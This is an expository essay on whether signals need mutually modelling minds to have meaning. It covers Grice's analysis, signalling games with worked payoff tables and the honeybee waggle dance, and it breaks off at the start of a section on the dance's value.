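# Whether signals need minds that model each other to have meaning, and how meaning differs from value

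## What meaning, value and mutual modelling are

Communication takes place when one party's behaviour affects another through a signal. Biologists, linguists and philosophers disagree about whether a signal can have meaning if nobody intends it to mean anything. Some hold that meaning needs minds on both sides, with a speaker who intends a hearer to recognise what she is trying to do and a hearer who recognises it. Others hold that a bee's dance also has meaning because of what such dances have long done for bees. The dispute began over human speech and animal signals and now extends to computer programs that hold conversations.

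A signal's informational content, its value and what its sender means by it are different things. Suppose the conductor on an old-fashioned city bus rings the bell three times, which means that the bus is full, and the driver passes the next stop. The rings are evidence because conductors mostly ring three times when the seats are taken, so anyone who hears them should think a full bus more likely than before. That change in probability is the signal's informational content. The signal's value is how much better each party does because of it. Here, the driver saves a minute and the conductor avoids an argument on the platform. What the conductor means, that the bus is full, can be true or false, whereas value is an amount and can be neither. If he has miscounted and two seats are free upstairs, what he meant is false, even though the driver still saves a minute and three rings are still decent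 evidence in general.

The ringing of a bus bell is a signal because it exists for its effect on the driver. A full bus sits lower on its springs, and a passenger at the stop could infer from this that it is full, but the sagging doesn't exist to inform anyone. Biologists call this kind of evidence a cue.

### Natural and non-natural meaning

In *Meaning*, the British philosopher Paul Grice (1957) compared the remark "Those spots mean measles" with the remark that three rings of a bus bell mean the bus is full. If the spots meant measles, the patient must have had measles, but the rings can mean the bus is full even if the conductor has made a mistake. Unlike the spots, the rings also imply that somebody meant something by them, or at least should have, and their message can be put in quotation marks ("the bus is full"). Grice called the spots' kind of meaning natural and the bell's kind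 non-natural. He preferred this distinction to the older one between natural and conventional signs because certain gestures have non-natural meaning with no convention behind them.

Natural meaning in the strict sense is rare among signals, because it requires the sign to guarantee the thing it means. Students of animal behaviour have loosened this requirement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Communication* (2024) explains that the philosopher Andrea Scarantino requires only that the sign reliably indicate the thing. A monkey's eagle call can then naturally mean an eagle even if monkeys sometimes give it when no eagle is there. On this reading, natural meaning is very close to informational content.

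C. L. Stevenson tried to explain non-natural meaning through learning. He proposed, roughly, that a sign means something if it tends to produce an attitude in hearers and tends to result from that attitude in speakers, because of a history of conditioning in communication. Grice objected that many people put on a tail coat when they expect to go to a dance, and many who see them do it have learned to conclude that they are going to one, yet putting on a tail coat does not mean that one is going to a dance. Stevenson could exclude this case by insisting that the conditioning come from use *in communication*, but then he would be assuming what he set out to explain. Anyone who wants to derive meaning from a history of use has to explain how the bell's history differs from the coat's in a way that gives only the bell meaning.

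### Grice's analysis, clause by clause

What the coat lacks, on Grice's account, is a particular intention in its wearer. A speaker means something by an utterance (a word that here covers gestures, drawings and rings on a bell) if she produces it intending:

1. that some audience respond in a certain way, for instance by believing or doing something;
2. that the audience recognise that she intends this response;
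3. that this recognition be at least part of the audience's reason for responding so.

Intending to produce a response in someone is not enough for meaning. A man who leaves someone else's handkerchief near a murder scene intends the detective to believe that its owner is the murderer, but he has not told the detective anything, and his plan works only if the detective never discovers it.

The second clause rules him out by requiring an overt intention, one that he means the audience to notice. Grice thought this still let in too much. Herod presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist, intending her to believe that John is dead and no doubt intending her to see that he intends it. A child who feels faint lets its mother see how pale it is. Both deliberately and openly let someone know something, but Grice did not count this as telling.

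For Grice, a speaker means something only if they intend the audience to respond partly because it recognises that intention. If Mr X is shown a photograph of his wife being too familiar with Mr Y, he will believe what it shows, just as he would if he had found it by accident. If someone draws him the same scene, whether he believes it depends on whether he thinks the artist is informing him or just doodling. Grice wanted to say that the drawing meant something and the photograph did not. He drew the same distinction between a policeman who stops a car by waving and one who stops it by standing in the road. The recognition must also be a reason for the response, not just a cause of it. If a man involuntarily blushed whenever he recognised that a special grunt was intended to make him blush, Grice thought the grunt would mean nothing.

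Later philosophers have doubted this third clause the most. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication* points out that not everyone shares the intuition about the photograph, and reminders are a harder problem. Somebody who has forgotten that a woman's name is Rose may remember it when a friend holds up a rose. The friend surely meant that her name was Rose, yet seeing the flower was enough to prompt the memory, without any reasoning about the friend's intentions. Several of Grice's followers would drop or weaken the clause for this reason. Grice kept it in his 1969 paper and changed the intended response instead. On his revised account, a reminder is meant to produce an *activated* belief, and a student who tells an examiner the date of Waterloo intends the examiner to believe that the student believes it.

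An example that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Dennis Stampe seems to satisfy all three clauses but is still not open communication. A man playing bridge against his boss wants the boss to win and to know that he wants it. When he gets a good hand, he smiles in a way slightly unlike a spontaneous smile. He intends the boss to notice the difference, but also to think that the smile was supposed to pass for a real one. He is therefore hiding his intention that the boss notice the difference. Adding a clause to rule out this deception leaves room for a more complex one at the next level. Grice preferred to ban hidden intentions altogether. Stephen Schiffer required the speaker to aim at mutual knowledge, where each party knows what she intends, knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

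In *Gricean Communication and Cognitive Development*, Moore follows a version that replaces the clause about reasons with the ban on deception. More creatures may qualify under this version, because it doesn't require a speaker to intend to give someone a reason, which may take a concept of belief.

### What overtness adds

The cognitive scientist Thom Scott-Phillips (2015), in *Nonhuman Primate Communication, Pragmatics, and the Origins of Language*, splits the speaker's intention into two layers. The informative intention is to change what the audience believes or otherwise represents. The communicative intention, in his narrow use of the term, is that the audience recognise the informative one. (Many philosophers use "communicative intention" for Grice's whole compound.)

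Suppose Mary feels ill and wants Peter to know it. She can catch his eye and point to her pale forehead, or she can pretend to be asleep with her forehead where he is bound to see it. The evidence and her informative intention are the same in both cases, and so is the value to her if he fetches a blanket. But only the pointing is overt, because she wants Peter to see that she is informing him, which she tries to hide when she pretends to be asleep.

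This changes what Peter can do with the evidence. If he sees nothing odd about Mary's forehead, he can ask the pointing Mary what she meant, whereas the sleeping Mary has done nothing he could ask about. Pointing may also work where the evidence is poor. Even if her forehead looks normal, Peter has to explain why she wants him to look at it, and he may infer the headache that way. Whether the pointing Mary *means* that she is ill depends on the disputed third clause. Her case resembles that of Grice's pale child. If her pallor would convince Peter by itself, she probably doesn't mean it on Grice's original analysis, which would treat her case like the photograph, but she does mean it if the third clause is dropped.

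An act can involve a good deal of thought about another person's mind even when nobody means anything by it. *Great ape interaction* (Scott-Phillips and Heintz, 2023) describes a dinner guest who would like more wine but thinks it rude to ask, so she puts her empty glass in a conspicuous place while the host's back is turned. He refills it without realising that she wanted him to notice. To do this, she has to consider what he will see, what he will infer and what he will fail to infer.

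Overtness can be hard to identify from behaviour alone. In another of Scott-Phillips and Heintz's examples, Jane and Paul walk towards each other on a narrow street, and Jane steps to the right in a slightly exaggerated way. She may be making her movement easier to see, and so revealing her intention to pass on the right. Or she may want Paul to notice the exaggeration and take it as an effort to inform him. A film of the street could look the same in either case, which makes it hard to test for communicative intentions in creatures that cannot be asked about them.

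### Speakers and sentences

In *Paul Grice and the Philosophy of Language*, Neale stresses that Grice distinguished what a sentence means, what someone said by uttering it, and what that person meant. For example, Alice asks Bill whether he wants to go to the cinema, and Bill replies, "I have to work." The sentence meaning is that the speaker, whoever that is, has to work, while the speaker meaning is that Bill is not coming.

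Grice took speaker meaning to be more basic than sentence meaning, because he thought sentences mean what they do because of what people standardly mean by them. In support of this view, people can mean things without using a sentence. For example, a woman asked how she is feeling may answer by pulling a bottle of aspirin out of her handbag. Mark Platts objected that nobody has ever uttered most of the sentences of a language, so no speaker has ever meant anything by them. Griceans reply that intentions fix the meanings of words, which then fix the meanings of new sentences. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody has yet worked this out in detail.

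Sentence meaning can also take effect when the speaker does not intend it. A poker player who says "check" has checked, even if he intended to bet. Grice granted that a red traffic light means that the traffic is to stop, though it would be very unnatural to say that somebody, such as the city corporation, meant this by the change to red. He still thought the light's meaning involved some background reference to somebody's intentions. He did not settle how far back in a signal's history those intentions may lie.

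### Mindreading and its orders

Mindreading means representing another's beliefs, knowledge, desires or intentions. If a bus driver hears three rings, the signal that the bus is full, but sees empty seats in his mirror, he may conclude that the conductor has miscounted and so represent the conductor's false belief. In mutual modelling, each person represents how the other represents him. Suppose the conductor expects the driver to take the rings as the conductor's way of informing him, and not as a schoolboy playing with the bell. If the driver takes them that way and knows that the conductor is counting on it, the two are modelling each other.

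The bus could run without the driver and the bell-ringer modelling each other's minds. The driver could simply have learned not to stop after three rings, and a device that counts passengers could ring the bell when the bus is full.

Philosophers measure the depth of such attributions by counting the mental states nested in them. "She wants him to run" is first-order. "She wants him to believe that there is a leopard" is second-order. Dan Sperber counts four orders in an ordinary act of communication, which Moore illustrates with two foragers. One points at a patch of earth to inform the other that they could dig there for tubers. On Sperber's view, to understand her he must grasp that she *intends* him to *believe* that she *intends* him to *believe* that there are tubers. The inner pair of states corresponds to Grice's intended response and the outer pair to the intended recognition.

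### Three answers

Sperber and his collaborator Deirdre Wilson accept that consequence, as does Scott-Phillips. On their view, meaning in the full sense requires mutual modelling. Scott-Phillips contrasts two ways of communicating. A code works by association alone. Bacteria, for example, release a molecule and change their behaviour when its concentration passes a threshold. In ostensive, or overt, communication, the sender supplies evidence of her intentions and the receiver infers what they are. He says that ostensive communication needs mindreading almost by definition. He is right, but because the claim rests on a definition, it cannot show that everything with a meaning is ostensive. His bolder claim is that people could already communicate by showing their intentions before they had words, and that words made them far better at it. Most theorists assume the reverse, that shared codes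 make linguistic communication possible and inference about intentions then makes it more powerful. He points out that even "Thank you" can express many different things, which hearers tell apart by reasoning about the speaker.

Moore keeps the intentions but argues that they require less complex thought. His forager first does something to catch her companion's attention, and then points. She intends the first act to make him attend to her gesture, and the second to make him look at the ground. Neither intention is about a belief, and he can grasp them one after the other, each as a first-order attribution. Moore argues that together they satisfy the clauses on response and recognition, because anyone who deliberately draws attention to what she is doing intends others to know what she is doing. A critic can ask whether that follows for a creature with no thoughts about what others know.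 Much of the disagreement over apes and infants depends on whether it does.

Dorit Bar-On doubts that early communication rested on such inferences. In Moore's summary, she holds that expressive behaviour, such as gaze, posture, tone of voice and facial expressions of emotion, gives others direct knowledge of a state of mind. On this view, a frightened face shows fear to anyone who sees it, whether or not the frightened person intends it to. Moore thinks such behaviour helps others interpret intentional acts. Both take a modest view of what communication requires of minds, but they disagree about whether it requires Gricean intentions.

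The remaining answer requires no intentions, only a history of use or selection. For Ruth Millikan, a leading defender of teleosemantics, content comes from what a signal's past uses did for its users. Brian Skyrms used game theory to show how senders and receivers can arrive at a working set of signals by evolution or trial and error, without understanding what they are doing. These theorists can answer the tail-coat objection. People do not generally put on tail coats because of what onlookers will conclude, whereas conductors keep ringing because of what drivers do. The theorists can also account for error. If the practice of ringing survives because it steers drivers past stops when buses are full, then three rings on a half-empty bus are false, whatever anyone intended. Grice's tests tied the possibility of error to somebody having meant something, but if Millikan is right, a signal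 can be false even when nobody meant anything by it.

Which behaviours count as communication depends on the account chosen. Palazzolo (2026), in *What is Animal Communication?*, shows this with cases on which the standard accounts conflict. An involuntary groan carries information about pain, but the groaner does not intend it to, and groans may not have evolved to influence anyone. A red deer's roar evolved to make rivals retreat and carries information about the deer's size, whether or not the deer has Gricean intentions. The maker of an improvised gesture means something by it, though the gesture has no selected function and no earlier correlation with its message. Palazzolo thinks that Millikan's theory is broad enough to bring animal and human communication under one concept. But she also thinks that such a broad concept is less useful for explaining how language evolved, and that researchers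 studying that question would do better to look for psychological continuities, which fewer species share.

Finally, intention concerns what the sender does, while understanding concerns what the receiver does. A nurse who hears the groan may understand that the patient is in pain, although the patient meant nothing by it. A traveller who mimes a toothache to a shopkeeper means something even if the shopkeeper does not understand her. Either can therefore occur without the other, so evidence of one is not evidence of the other. However carefully the bus driver interprets the rings, this does not show what the conductor, or a device in the conductor's place, intends by them.

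## Signalling games between players without minds

If a history of use can give a signal meaning without anyone intending it, signals should be able to have meaning in a system whose parties have no intentions. Game theorists study such systems. These systems are artificial, but because the theorist sets every probability and payoff, they can calculate a signal's content and its value and see whether the two go together.

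### Lewis's game

The American philosopher David Lewis introduced signalling games in his book *Convention* (1969), where he answered W. V. Quine's attacks on the idea that meanings are conventional. A game has two players, a sender and a receiver. The sender sees what state the world is in but can only send a signal. The receiver sees only the signal and chooses an act. Each player's payoff depends on the state and the act.

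Planer and Godfrey-Smith retell Lewis's example of Paul Revere's lanterns in *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination*. The sexton of the Old North Church in Boston watches for the British army. He hangs one lantern in the tower if the army is coming by land and two if it is coming by sea, and Revere prepares the defence accordingly. The opposite code would have worked just as well. But once both men use this one, neither can gain by changing his rule alone, because Revere would then prepare for the wrong invasion. Game theorists call such a pair of rules a Nash equilibrium, and a strict one if whoever changes alone does worse.

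Lewis assumed that his players were rational, mostly wanted the same things, and had common knowledge of their situation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge*, he was the first philosopher to analyse that idea fully. Schiffer called it mutual knowledge and required speakers to aim at it. Common knowledge requires more than everyone knowing the same thing. In an example from the encyclopedia, every student in a class knows that the instructor will be late, but they may not know that the others know. The sexton chooses his lanterns by what he expects Revere to make of them, and Revere reads them by what he expects the sexton to do. Lewis's players therefore model each other's minds, and his explanation of meaning takes their beliefs and intentions for granted.

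### Selection in place of reasoning

In 1996 Skyrms dropped the assumptions of rationality and common knowledge. His players follow rules, and rules that earn higher payoffs become more common. Suppose two states are equally likely, and both players earn a payoff only when the receiver's act fits the state. If slightly more senders happen to use signal M1 in state S1 than in S2, then receivers who answer M1 with the act that suits S1 will do slightly better than other receivers, and their rule will spread. Senders who use M1 in S1 will then do better too, so a small chance imbalance can grow into a code that nobody foresaw.

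Selection does not always produce a code. Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017), in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, explain that when one state is much more likely than the other, populations often settle into "pooling", where senders send the same signal in both states and receivers ignore it and do whatever suits the more likely state. Such a population is hard for signallers to invade because individuals who act on signals do badly when they meet senders whose signals are uninformative, and ignoring signals already works well.

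Natural selection is one of several processes that can stabilise a code. Planer and Godfrey-Smith add trial-and-error learning, imitation of successful individuals, and rational choice, ordered from least to most thought required. In rational choice, each side adjusts to what it expects the other to do, whereas natural selection and trial-and-error learning adjust behaviour according to its past results. The resulting code can look the same either way, so a well-coordinated pair of rules is no evidence that the players are modelling each other.

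### Two kinds of content

Skyrms rejected Grice's distinction. "I say that all meaning is natural meaning," he wrote in a draft of his book *Signals* (2008). He also defined a signal's informational content as a list of numbers, one for each state. Each number is the base-2 logarithm of a ratio: the state's probability given the signal, divided by its probability beforehand. The number is positive if the signal makes the state more likely, negative if it makes the state less likely, and zero if it makes no difference. If the signal rules the state out, Skyrms writes minus infinity. When a signal rules out some states, it also has what he calls propositional content, namely that one of the remaining states obtains.

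Shea and colleagues simplify this by listing the probabilities of the states after the signal. If there are four equally likely states and a signal rules out all but the second, its content on their scheme is (0, 1, 0, 0). They add that a signal that changes no probabilities has no informational content.

The informational content of a signal does not depend on whether the signal is useful. It would stay the same even if receivers responded to every signal with the worst possible act. Birch showed in *Propositional content in signalling systems* (2014) that informational content also cannot be false. A signal rules out a state only if senders never send it in that state, so it is never sent in a state that would make its content false. Birch declines to relax this requirement by letting a signal rule out any state whose probability it lowers to, say, 0.01. He takes his reason from the philosopher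 Fred Dretske. If one signal carries the information that a second has occurred, and the second carries the information that it is raining, the first should carry the information that it is raining. Small chances of error add up along such a chain, so the first signal could miss the threshold for rain even if each link met its own.

Shea and colleagues propose functional content to make room for falsehood. They work it out as follows:

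1. Check that some selection process, which may be learning, holds the players' rules at an equilibrium, and that the receiver answers this signal differently from at least one other. Otherwise the signal has no functional content.
2. Find each player's baseline, which is what that player would earn on average if the receiver always did whichever single act was best for it without signals.
3. Pick out the states in which the sender sends the signal and *both* players then earn more than their baselines.
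4. For each of these states, take the smaller of the two players' gains over baseline and multiply it by the state's probability given the signal.
5. Rescale the results so that they add up to one.

If only one state remains, that state is the signal's content. If several remain, the content is that one or another of them obtains, and the numbers measure how much each contributes to keeping the signal in use. Shea and colleagues regard this as a finer-grained version of teleosemantics.

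### The bottleneck game

The two kinds of content come apart in a game that Shea and colleagues take from Skyrms. It has three equally likely states but only two signals. The sender and the receiver always earn the same amount:

| | A1 | A2 | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| S2 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| S3 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

In one equilibrium, the sender sends M1 in both S1 and S2, and the receiver answers with A1. The sender sends M2 in S3, and the receiver answers with A3. The receiver never does A2, although it would be best in S2. Even so, no other use of two signals would give a higher payoff.

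After M1, S1 and S2 each have a probability of one half and S3 is impossible, so the informational content of M1 is S1-or-S2. Its functional content depends on the baseline payoff. Without signals, A1 and A2 would each average 3⅔ and A3 would average 4, so the baseline is 4. M1 leads to a payoff of 7 in S1, which is above the baseline, but only 4 in S2, which equals it, so its functional content is just S1. M2 has the content S3 on both accounts.

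We can calculate what the signals are worth from Shea and colleagues' payoffs, though they do not do so. With signals, the players average (7 + 4 + 10) ÷ 3 = 7 instead of 4, so signalling is worth 3 a round. Each signal's contribution is the payoff from what the receiver does after it, minus the payoff from A3, which the receiver would do without signals. After M1, A1 earns 5.5 on average and A3 would have earned 1, so M1 is worth 4.5 each time the sender sends it. After M2, the receiver does A3, as it would have anyway, so M2 is worth nothing.

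Skyrms also measures the quantity of information in a signal by averaging the logarithms in its list, weighting each by the probability of its state after the signal. M1 raises the probabilities of two states from 1/3 to 1/2, so it carries 0.58 bits. M2 raises the probability of one state from 1/3 to 1, so it carries 1.58 bits.

| | Informational content | Functional content | Quantity of information | Value when sent |
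|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | S1-or-S2 | S1 | 0.58 bits | 4.5 |
| M2 | S3 | S3 | 1.58 bits | 0 |

The signal that carries more information is therefore the worthless one. Content does not determine value either. Doubling every payoff in the game raises the value of M1 from 4.5 to 9 but leaves its informational and functional content unchanged. The informational content depends only on the sender's rule and the probabilities of the states, and the rescaling in the last step of the recipe cancels the effect of the doubling on the functional content.

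The game also exposes a weakness in the definition. When the sender sends M1 in S2, the signal's functional content is false, because the state is not S1. (Shea and colleagues overlook this when they describe a later game as the first of their cases in which a signal is sometimes false.) Yet M1 helps the players nearly as much in S2 as in S1. They gain 4 in S2, where A3 would have given them 0, and 5 in S1. The content excludes S2 only because the definition compares the payoff there with an average over all the states. If A1's payoff in S2 were 4.1 instead of 4, the weights would barely change, but S2 would enter the content and M1 would never be false.

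### Deception without intention

Shea and colleagues adapt their example of deception from a model of courtship by Zollman, Bergstrom and Huttegger. Males are of high or low quality. A male gets a payoff of 2 if he mates. A female gets 2 if she mates with a high-quality male and 0 if she mates with a low-quality one. If she refuses, both get 1. A male can display, which lowers his payoff by ¼ if he is of high quality and by ½ if he is of low quality.

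The game has an equilibrium in which high-quality males always display, low-quality males sometimes do, and females accept half of the males that display and none of the others. A low-quality male who displays gets an average payoff of 1.5 before the cost of displaying and 1 after it. He would also get 1 by not displaying, so he has no reason to change. A high-quality male gets 1.25 after the cost, so he does better by displaying. A female would accept every displaying male if accepting had a higher payoff than refusing, and none if it had a lower one. Because she accepts only half, the two payoffs must be equal, which happens when exactly half of the displays come from low-quality males. If a quarter of all males are of high quality, for example, a third of the low-quality males must display.

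The display makes high quality more likely but rules nothing out, so it has no propositional content in Skyrms's sense. It does have functional content. Both baselines are 1, since without signals a female would do best to refuse everyone. Both parties average more than 1 when a high-quality male displays, but the female averages only 0.5 when a low-quality male does. The functional content is therefore "high-quality male", which is false half the time.

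For Shea and colleagues, deception occurs when a signal with false content leads the receiver to act in a way that benefits the sender and harms the receiver. If the female refuses a bluffing male, he has only attempted deception. The male does not need to intend anything or have any idea what females believe. Grice's man with the handkerchief, by contrast, has to intend the detective to reach a false conclusion.

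Compared with refusing, a female gains 1 by accepting a high-quality male and loses 1 by accepting a bluffer. When she sees a display, she earns 1 on average, the same as if she refused every time, so the display is worth nothing to her. As with the bus bell, it is the display's content that can be false, since its value can only be high or low.

Skyrms would also find deception in a game where the sender only withholds information. In one game, the receiver does best with a different act in each of S1 and S2, while the sender does best with a third act in both. The sender uses one signal for the two states, and the receiver performs the third act, for a payoff of 8 instead of a possible 10. Skyrms calls this deceptive because the signal raises the probability of a state that is not the actual one. Shea and colleagues disagree, because the signal's content is S1-or-S2, which is true, and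 the receiver still does better than it would without signals. Skyrms's test seems too broad, since M1 in the bottleneck game also raises the probability of a state that is not the actual one, even though the players' interests are identical.

The requirement that deception harm the receiver may be too narrow. In *The Meaning of Biological Signals*, Artiga, Birch and Martínez report Birch's suggestion that some animals tell white lies. Adult pied babblers use a call that means "food" to get juveniles to follow them away from predators. The call is false and changes what the juveniles do, but it benefits them, so under this requirement it cannot be deception.

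### Whether functional content is meaning

A signal's functional content can be false on a particular occasion, as the bus bell's meaning can in Grice's example but the meaning of measles spots cannot. Other theories can also account for this, but the meaning they give a signal sometimes differs from its functional content.

In Birch's rival account, a signal's propositional content is the information it would carry at the "separating equilibrium" nearest to the population's actual state. In a separating equilibrium, each state of the world has its own signal. Birch applies this to the Philip Sidney game, in which an animal that may be needy or healthy can ask a relative for help by sending a signal that lowers its own payoff. At one equilibrium, needy animals always ask and healthy ones sometimes do. At the nearest separating equilibrium, only needy animals would ask. The signal therefore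 means that the sender is needy, and is false when a healthy animal sends it. The same reasoning seems to suit the courtship game. If displaying reduced a low-quality male's payoff by more than 1, he would never gain by bluffing, and only high-quality males would display.

In the bottleneck game, though, Birch's account gives M1 no settled content, because a separating equilibrium would need a third signal and M1 could then stand for either S1 or S2. Birch concedes the general problem with the example of a population that has 100 states and 99 signals, 98 of which each reliably indicate one state. He admits that it would be too strict to deny those 98 signals content just because the last one covers two states.

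Functional content has the opposite problem with costly signals. Some versions of the Philip Sidney game have equilibria at which signals match states perfectly, but both players are worse off than if they had never signalled. These signals have content on Birch's account but not on the definition of Shea and colleagues, because neither player ever does better than the baseline. Shea and colleagues suggest that a more local baseline might help, but do not settle the question.

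Birch also objects to explaining false signals by appeal to function. If a signal's function is to indicate something, a false signal would seem to be a malfunction, yet a bluffing animal may be working properly. This objection has force against theories on which signals exist to indicate things, but little against Shea and colleagues, who look at which states make acting on the signal beneficial. Those states sustain the response to the signal, and a bluff can exploit that response without the bluffer malfunctioning.

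Artiga, in *Models, Information and Meaning* (2020), questions how the states in a signalling model are chosen. A modeller of monkey alarm calls has to decide how many states to include and what they stand for. They could be eagles, leopards and snakes, or equally feathers, spotted fur and scaly skin. If the choice is up to the modeller, what a call means depends on the modeller's interests, though presumably it meant the same before anyone modelled it. If some principle settles the choice, such as counting only states that matter to the receiver's survival, that principle is probably already a theory of meaning, and the modeller has assumed what the model was meant to explain.

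Artiga aims this mainly at theories that identify meaning with information, but allows that functional content may share some of the trouble. The bottleneck game suggests that it does. Suppose a modeller treats S1 and S2 as a single state. A1 has an average payoff of 5.5 in that state, which is above the baseline of 4, so the merged state becomes the functional content of M1. Merging the states makes M1, which was false half the time, always true, without changing its value of 4.5 or the 0.58 bits it carries.

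Shea and colleagues could reply that S1 and S2 should not be merged because they have different payoffs. Birch considers distinguishing states by their payoffs, but notes that in nature payoffs may vary with very fine differences in the environment. That would be awkward for his account, since few populations would have a separate signal for each state. It is less awkward for functional content, which can cover many states with different weights, but the payoffs then largely determine what a signal means. Artiga would say that teleosemantics is the theory of meaning and that the game merely illustrates it. Shea and colleagues can accept most of that, since they present functional content as a version of teleosemantics.

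Shea and colleagues admit a further difficulty when the players' interests diverge. In a game that a referee suggested, the receiver has a safe act that gives both players a payoff of 2 in every state. The sender sends M1 in S1 and S2. The receiver's response to M1 gives the sender 5 in S1 and 0 in S2, and gives the receiver 0 in S1 and 5 in S2. No state puts both players above their baselines, so M1 has no shared functional content. Yet M1 is worth 0.5 to each player, since both average 2.5 after it instead of 2. One remedy is to say that M1 has the content S1 for the sender and S2 for the receiver, but then it is hard to say what the sender has communicated to the receiver. Another is to merge the two states, but Shea and colleagues have no rule for merging that avoids turning every case of partial pooling into perfect signalling, and they leave the question unsettled.

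Even when functional content is well defined, it doesn't specify whether a signal is a report or an order, as an ordinary translation would. In the bottleneck game, M1 could be a report that the state is S1 or an order to do A1. Lewis thought the difference depended on whether the sender or the receiver had more discretion. A signal is a report if the receiver is free to decide how to respond, and an order if the sender is free to decide when to send it. In the bottleneck game, the sender and receiver both follow fixed rules, so M1 is no more a report than an order.

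Planer and Godfrey-Smith conclude that it is a mistake to look for a single property of a signal that is its meaning. In their view, once we know the sender's and receiver's rules, what the rules achieve and why they persist, there is nothing more to know, and different relations between signal and world will matter for different purposes. This view fits the games well, because none of the proposed definitions gives a sensible answer in all of them. Shea and colleagues are also cautious, saying that the contents they define may be only "precursors to real semantic properties". That seems right, because the courtship display can be false, unlike measles spots, but the male doesn't mean anything by it.

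## The honeybee's waggle dance

In a signalling game, the theorist decides what the states of the world are and the value of each act. For a natural signal, biologists have to find out both by experiment. They have studied the western honeybee's waggle dance more closely than almost any other animal signal. The dance shows how a signal might be true or false without either party thinking about the other's mind.

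### The code and how followers use it

A forager that has found good flowers returns to the dark hive and walks a figure of eight on the vertical comb. On the straight middle stretch, called the waggle run, she shakes her body from side to side. She then circles back and repeats the run while other bees follow her, touching her with their antennae. The zoologist Karl von Frisch worked out in the 1940s what the runs indicate. Straight up on the comb stands for the sun's compass direction, and the angle between the run and the vertical equals the angle between the food and the sun. The longer the run lasts, the farther away the food is.

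Suppose a bee waggles at 45° to the right of vertical, the angle Mann (2018) uses in *Attribution of Information in Animal Interaction*, when the sun is due south. The food is then 45° to the right of the sun, to the southwest. If each run lasts two seconds, the food is perhaps two kilometres away, since a second of waggling stands very roughly for a kilometre. Later in the day, when the sun is in the southwest, a bee dancing for the same flowers runs straight up.

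Dancers also carry the scent of the flowers, so recruits might find the food by smell and ignore the dance. James Gould tested this in the 1970s by manipulating the light in the hive so that followers measured the angle of the dance from a different direction than the dancers did. Recruits then turned up at sites the dancers had never visited. In 2005 Riley and colleagues fixed small transponders to recruits and tracked them by radar. The bees flew roughly the course the dance indicated. When the researchers released recruits some distance from the hive, the bees flew the same course from there and so missed the food, which bees following a scent would not have done.

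Followers do not rely on the dance alone. In *Network-based diffusion analysis reveals context-specific dominance of dance communication in foraging honeybees*, Hasenjager, Hoppitt and Leadbeater (2020) analysed which bees had been in contact before each recruitment. Nearly all successful recruits to new sites had relied on dances, but foragers returning to sites they already knew relied mainly on smell. The news report *Honeybee dances reveal a new level of animal communication* describes an experiment in which recruits flew efficiently from a release site that resembled the hive's surroundings, but took longer and less direct routes from open grassland. The recruits seem to have compared the dance with their own memory of the landscape.

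In 1954 J. B. S. Haldane and Helen Spurway calculated how much a follower learns about direction. Without a dance, they assumed, recruits would scatter evenly through 360°. After one, their headings form a bell curve around the right direction, with a standard deviation σ of 14.7°. The information in bits is then

log₂(360/σ) − log₂√(2πe),

which comes to about 2.5. That is as much as learning which of five or six equal slices of the compass contains the food. It follows from the formula that doubling the scatter always removes exactly one bit. As Mann points out, the calculation holds whatever the cognitive powers of the bees.

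### How a dance can be false

Millikan's theory assigns the dance a content that can be false. Withrington, in *Teleosemantics and Animal Communication*, explains that the theory has a producer, which makes the signal, and a consumer, which uses it. Here they are the dancer and the follower. Natural selection preserved the follower's response because it led bees to food, which happened only when there was food at the place that the mapping rule assigned to the dance. Millikan calls such a requirement a *normal condition*, meaning one that must be part of an explanation of how the response worked when it did what it was selected for. A normal condition need not be usual. For Millikan, the dance's content is that this condition holds, which in the example above means that there is food two kilometres to the southwest.

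Suppose a farmer mows the field just after the dancer has left it. The bee dances as before, and her followers find no flowers. Her dance is false because the condition for their success does not hold, although she made no mistake and did not intend to deceive.

A dance can also be false because of how bees measure distance. *East Learns from West* (2008) explains that they judge it by optic flow, the movement of the scenery past their eyes. A bee whose route runs close to a wall would see more movement than usual, and her dance would indicate too great a distance, even though nothing is wrong with her.

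The mapping rule gives content even to a dance that no bee has performed before. Bees may never have danced at exactly 137° for exactly 1.83 seconds, so that dance would have no history of success. But bees have succeeded by following the same rule at other angles and durations, and the rule pairs this dance with a place too.

None of this requires a bee to represent another bee's mind. The dancer needs some mechanism that turns her flight into a pattern of movement, and the follower needs one that turns the pattern into a flight. The dancer need not intend her followers to believe anything, and they need not ask why she is dancing. Bees may have richer mental lives than this, but the content of the dance does not depend on whether they do.

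Even a dancer's sensitivity to her audience need not involve mindreading. In *The audience shapes the information content of the honey bee waggle dance*, Lin, Dong and colleagues (2026) used a suction device to remove bees from the part of the comb where dancers find followers. Dancers then attracted fewer followers, and their waggle runs varied more in both angle and duration. The average duration did not change significantly, so the dances still indicated about the same distance, but less precisely. In a second experiment, the researchers kept the comb equally crowded but replaced some adults with bees less than three days old, which do not follow dances. When 41% of the bees were this young, the angles again varied more, but the durations did not.

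Lin and colleagues do not think dancers adjust the message to suit the audience. When followers are scarce, a dancer walks farther between waggle runs, apparently looking for more followers. She then starts again on a new patch of comb, which makes it harder to repeat the same movement. She may detect followers by touch, and perhaps tell older bees from young ones by smell.

Dancing well also takes some learning. In 2023 Dong and colleagues studied groups of young bees that had no experienced dancers to follow. These bees began dancing spontaneously but danced badly and got distances wrong, according to Science News' *Honeybees waggle to communicate*. *The cognitive side of communication in social insects* (2025) adds that such bees' dances are more disordered and have larger angle errors.

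Teleosemantics can accommodate this, because Millikan allows a history of learning, as well as one of natural selection, to fix a signal's content. But the two histories could conflict. Suppose every dancer in an isolated colony waggled for too long, and followers learned by trial and error to fly a shorter distance. The dances would be false by the species' rule but true by the colony's. A teleosemanticist would then have to specify which history determines the content.

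### What the dance is worth

Biologists have measured the value of the dance by comparing colonies that can use its directions with colonies that cannot. On a horizontal comb, bees cannot use gravity to orient their dances. If light also reaches them evenly from all sides, their waggle runs point in random directions. A lamp on one side makes the runs indicate the direction of food again, because the bees treat the lamp as the sun.

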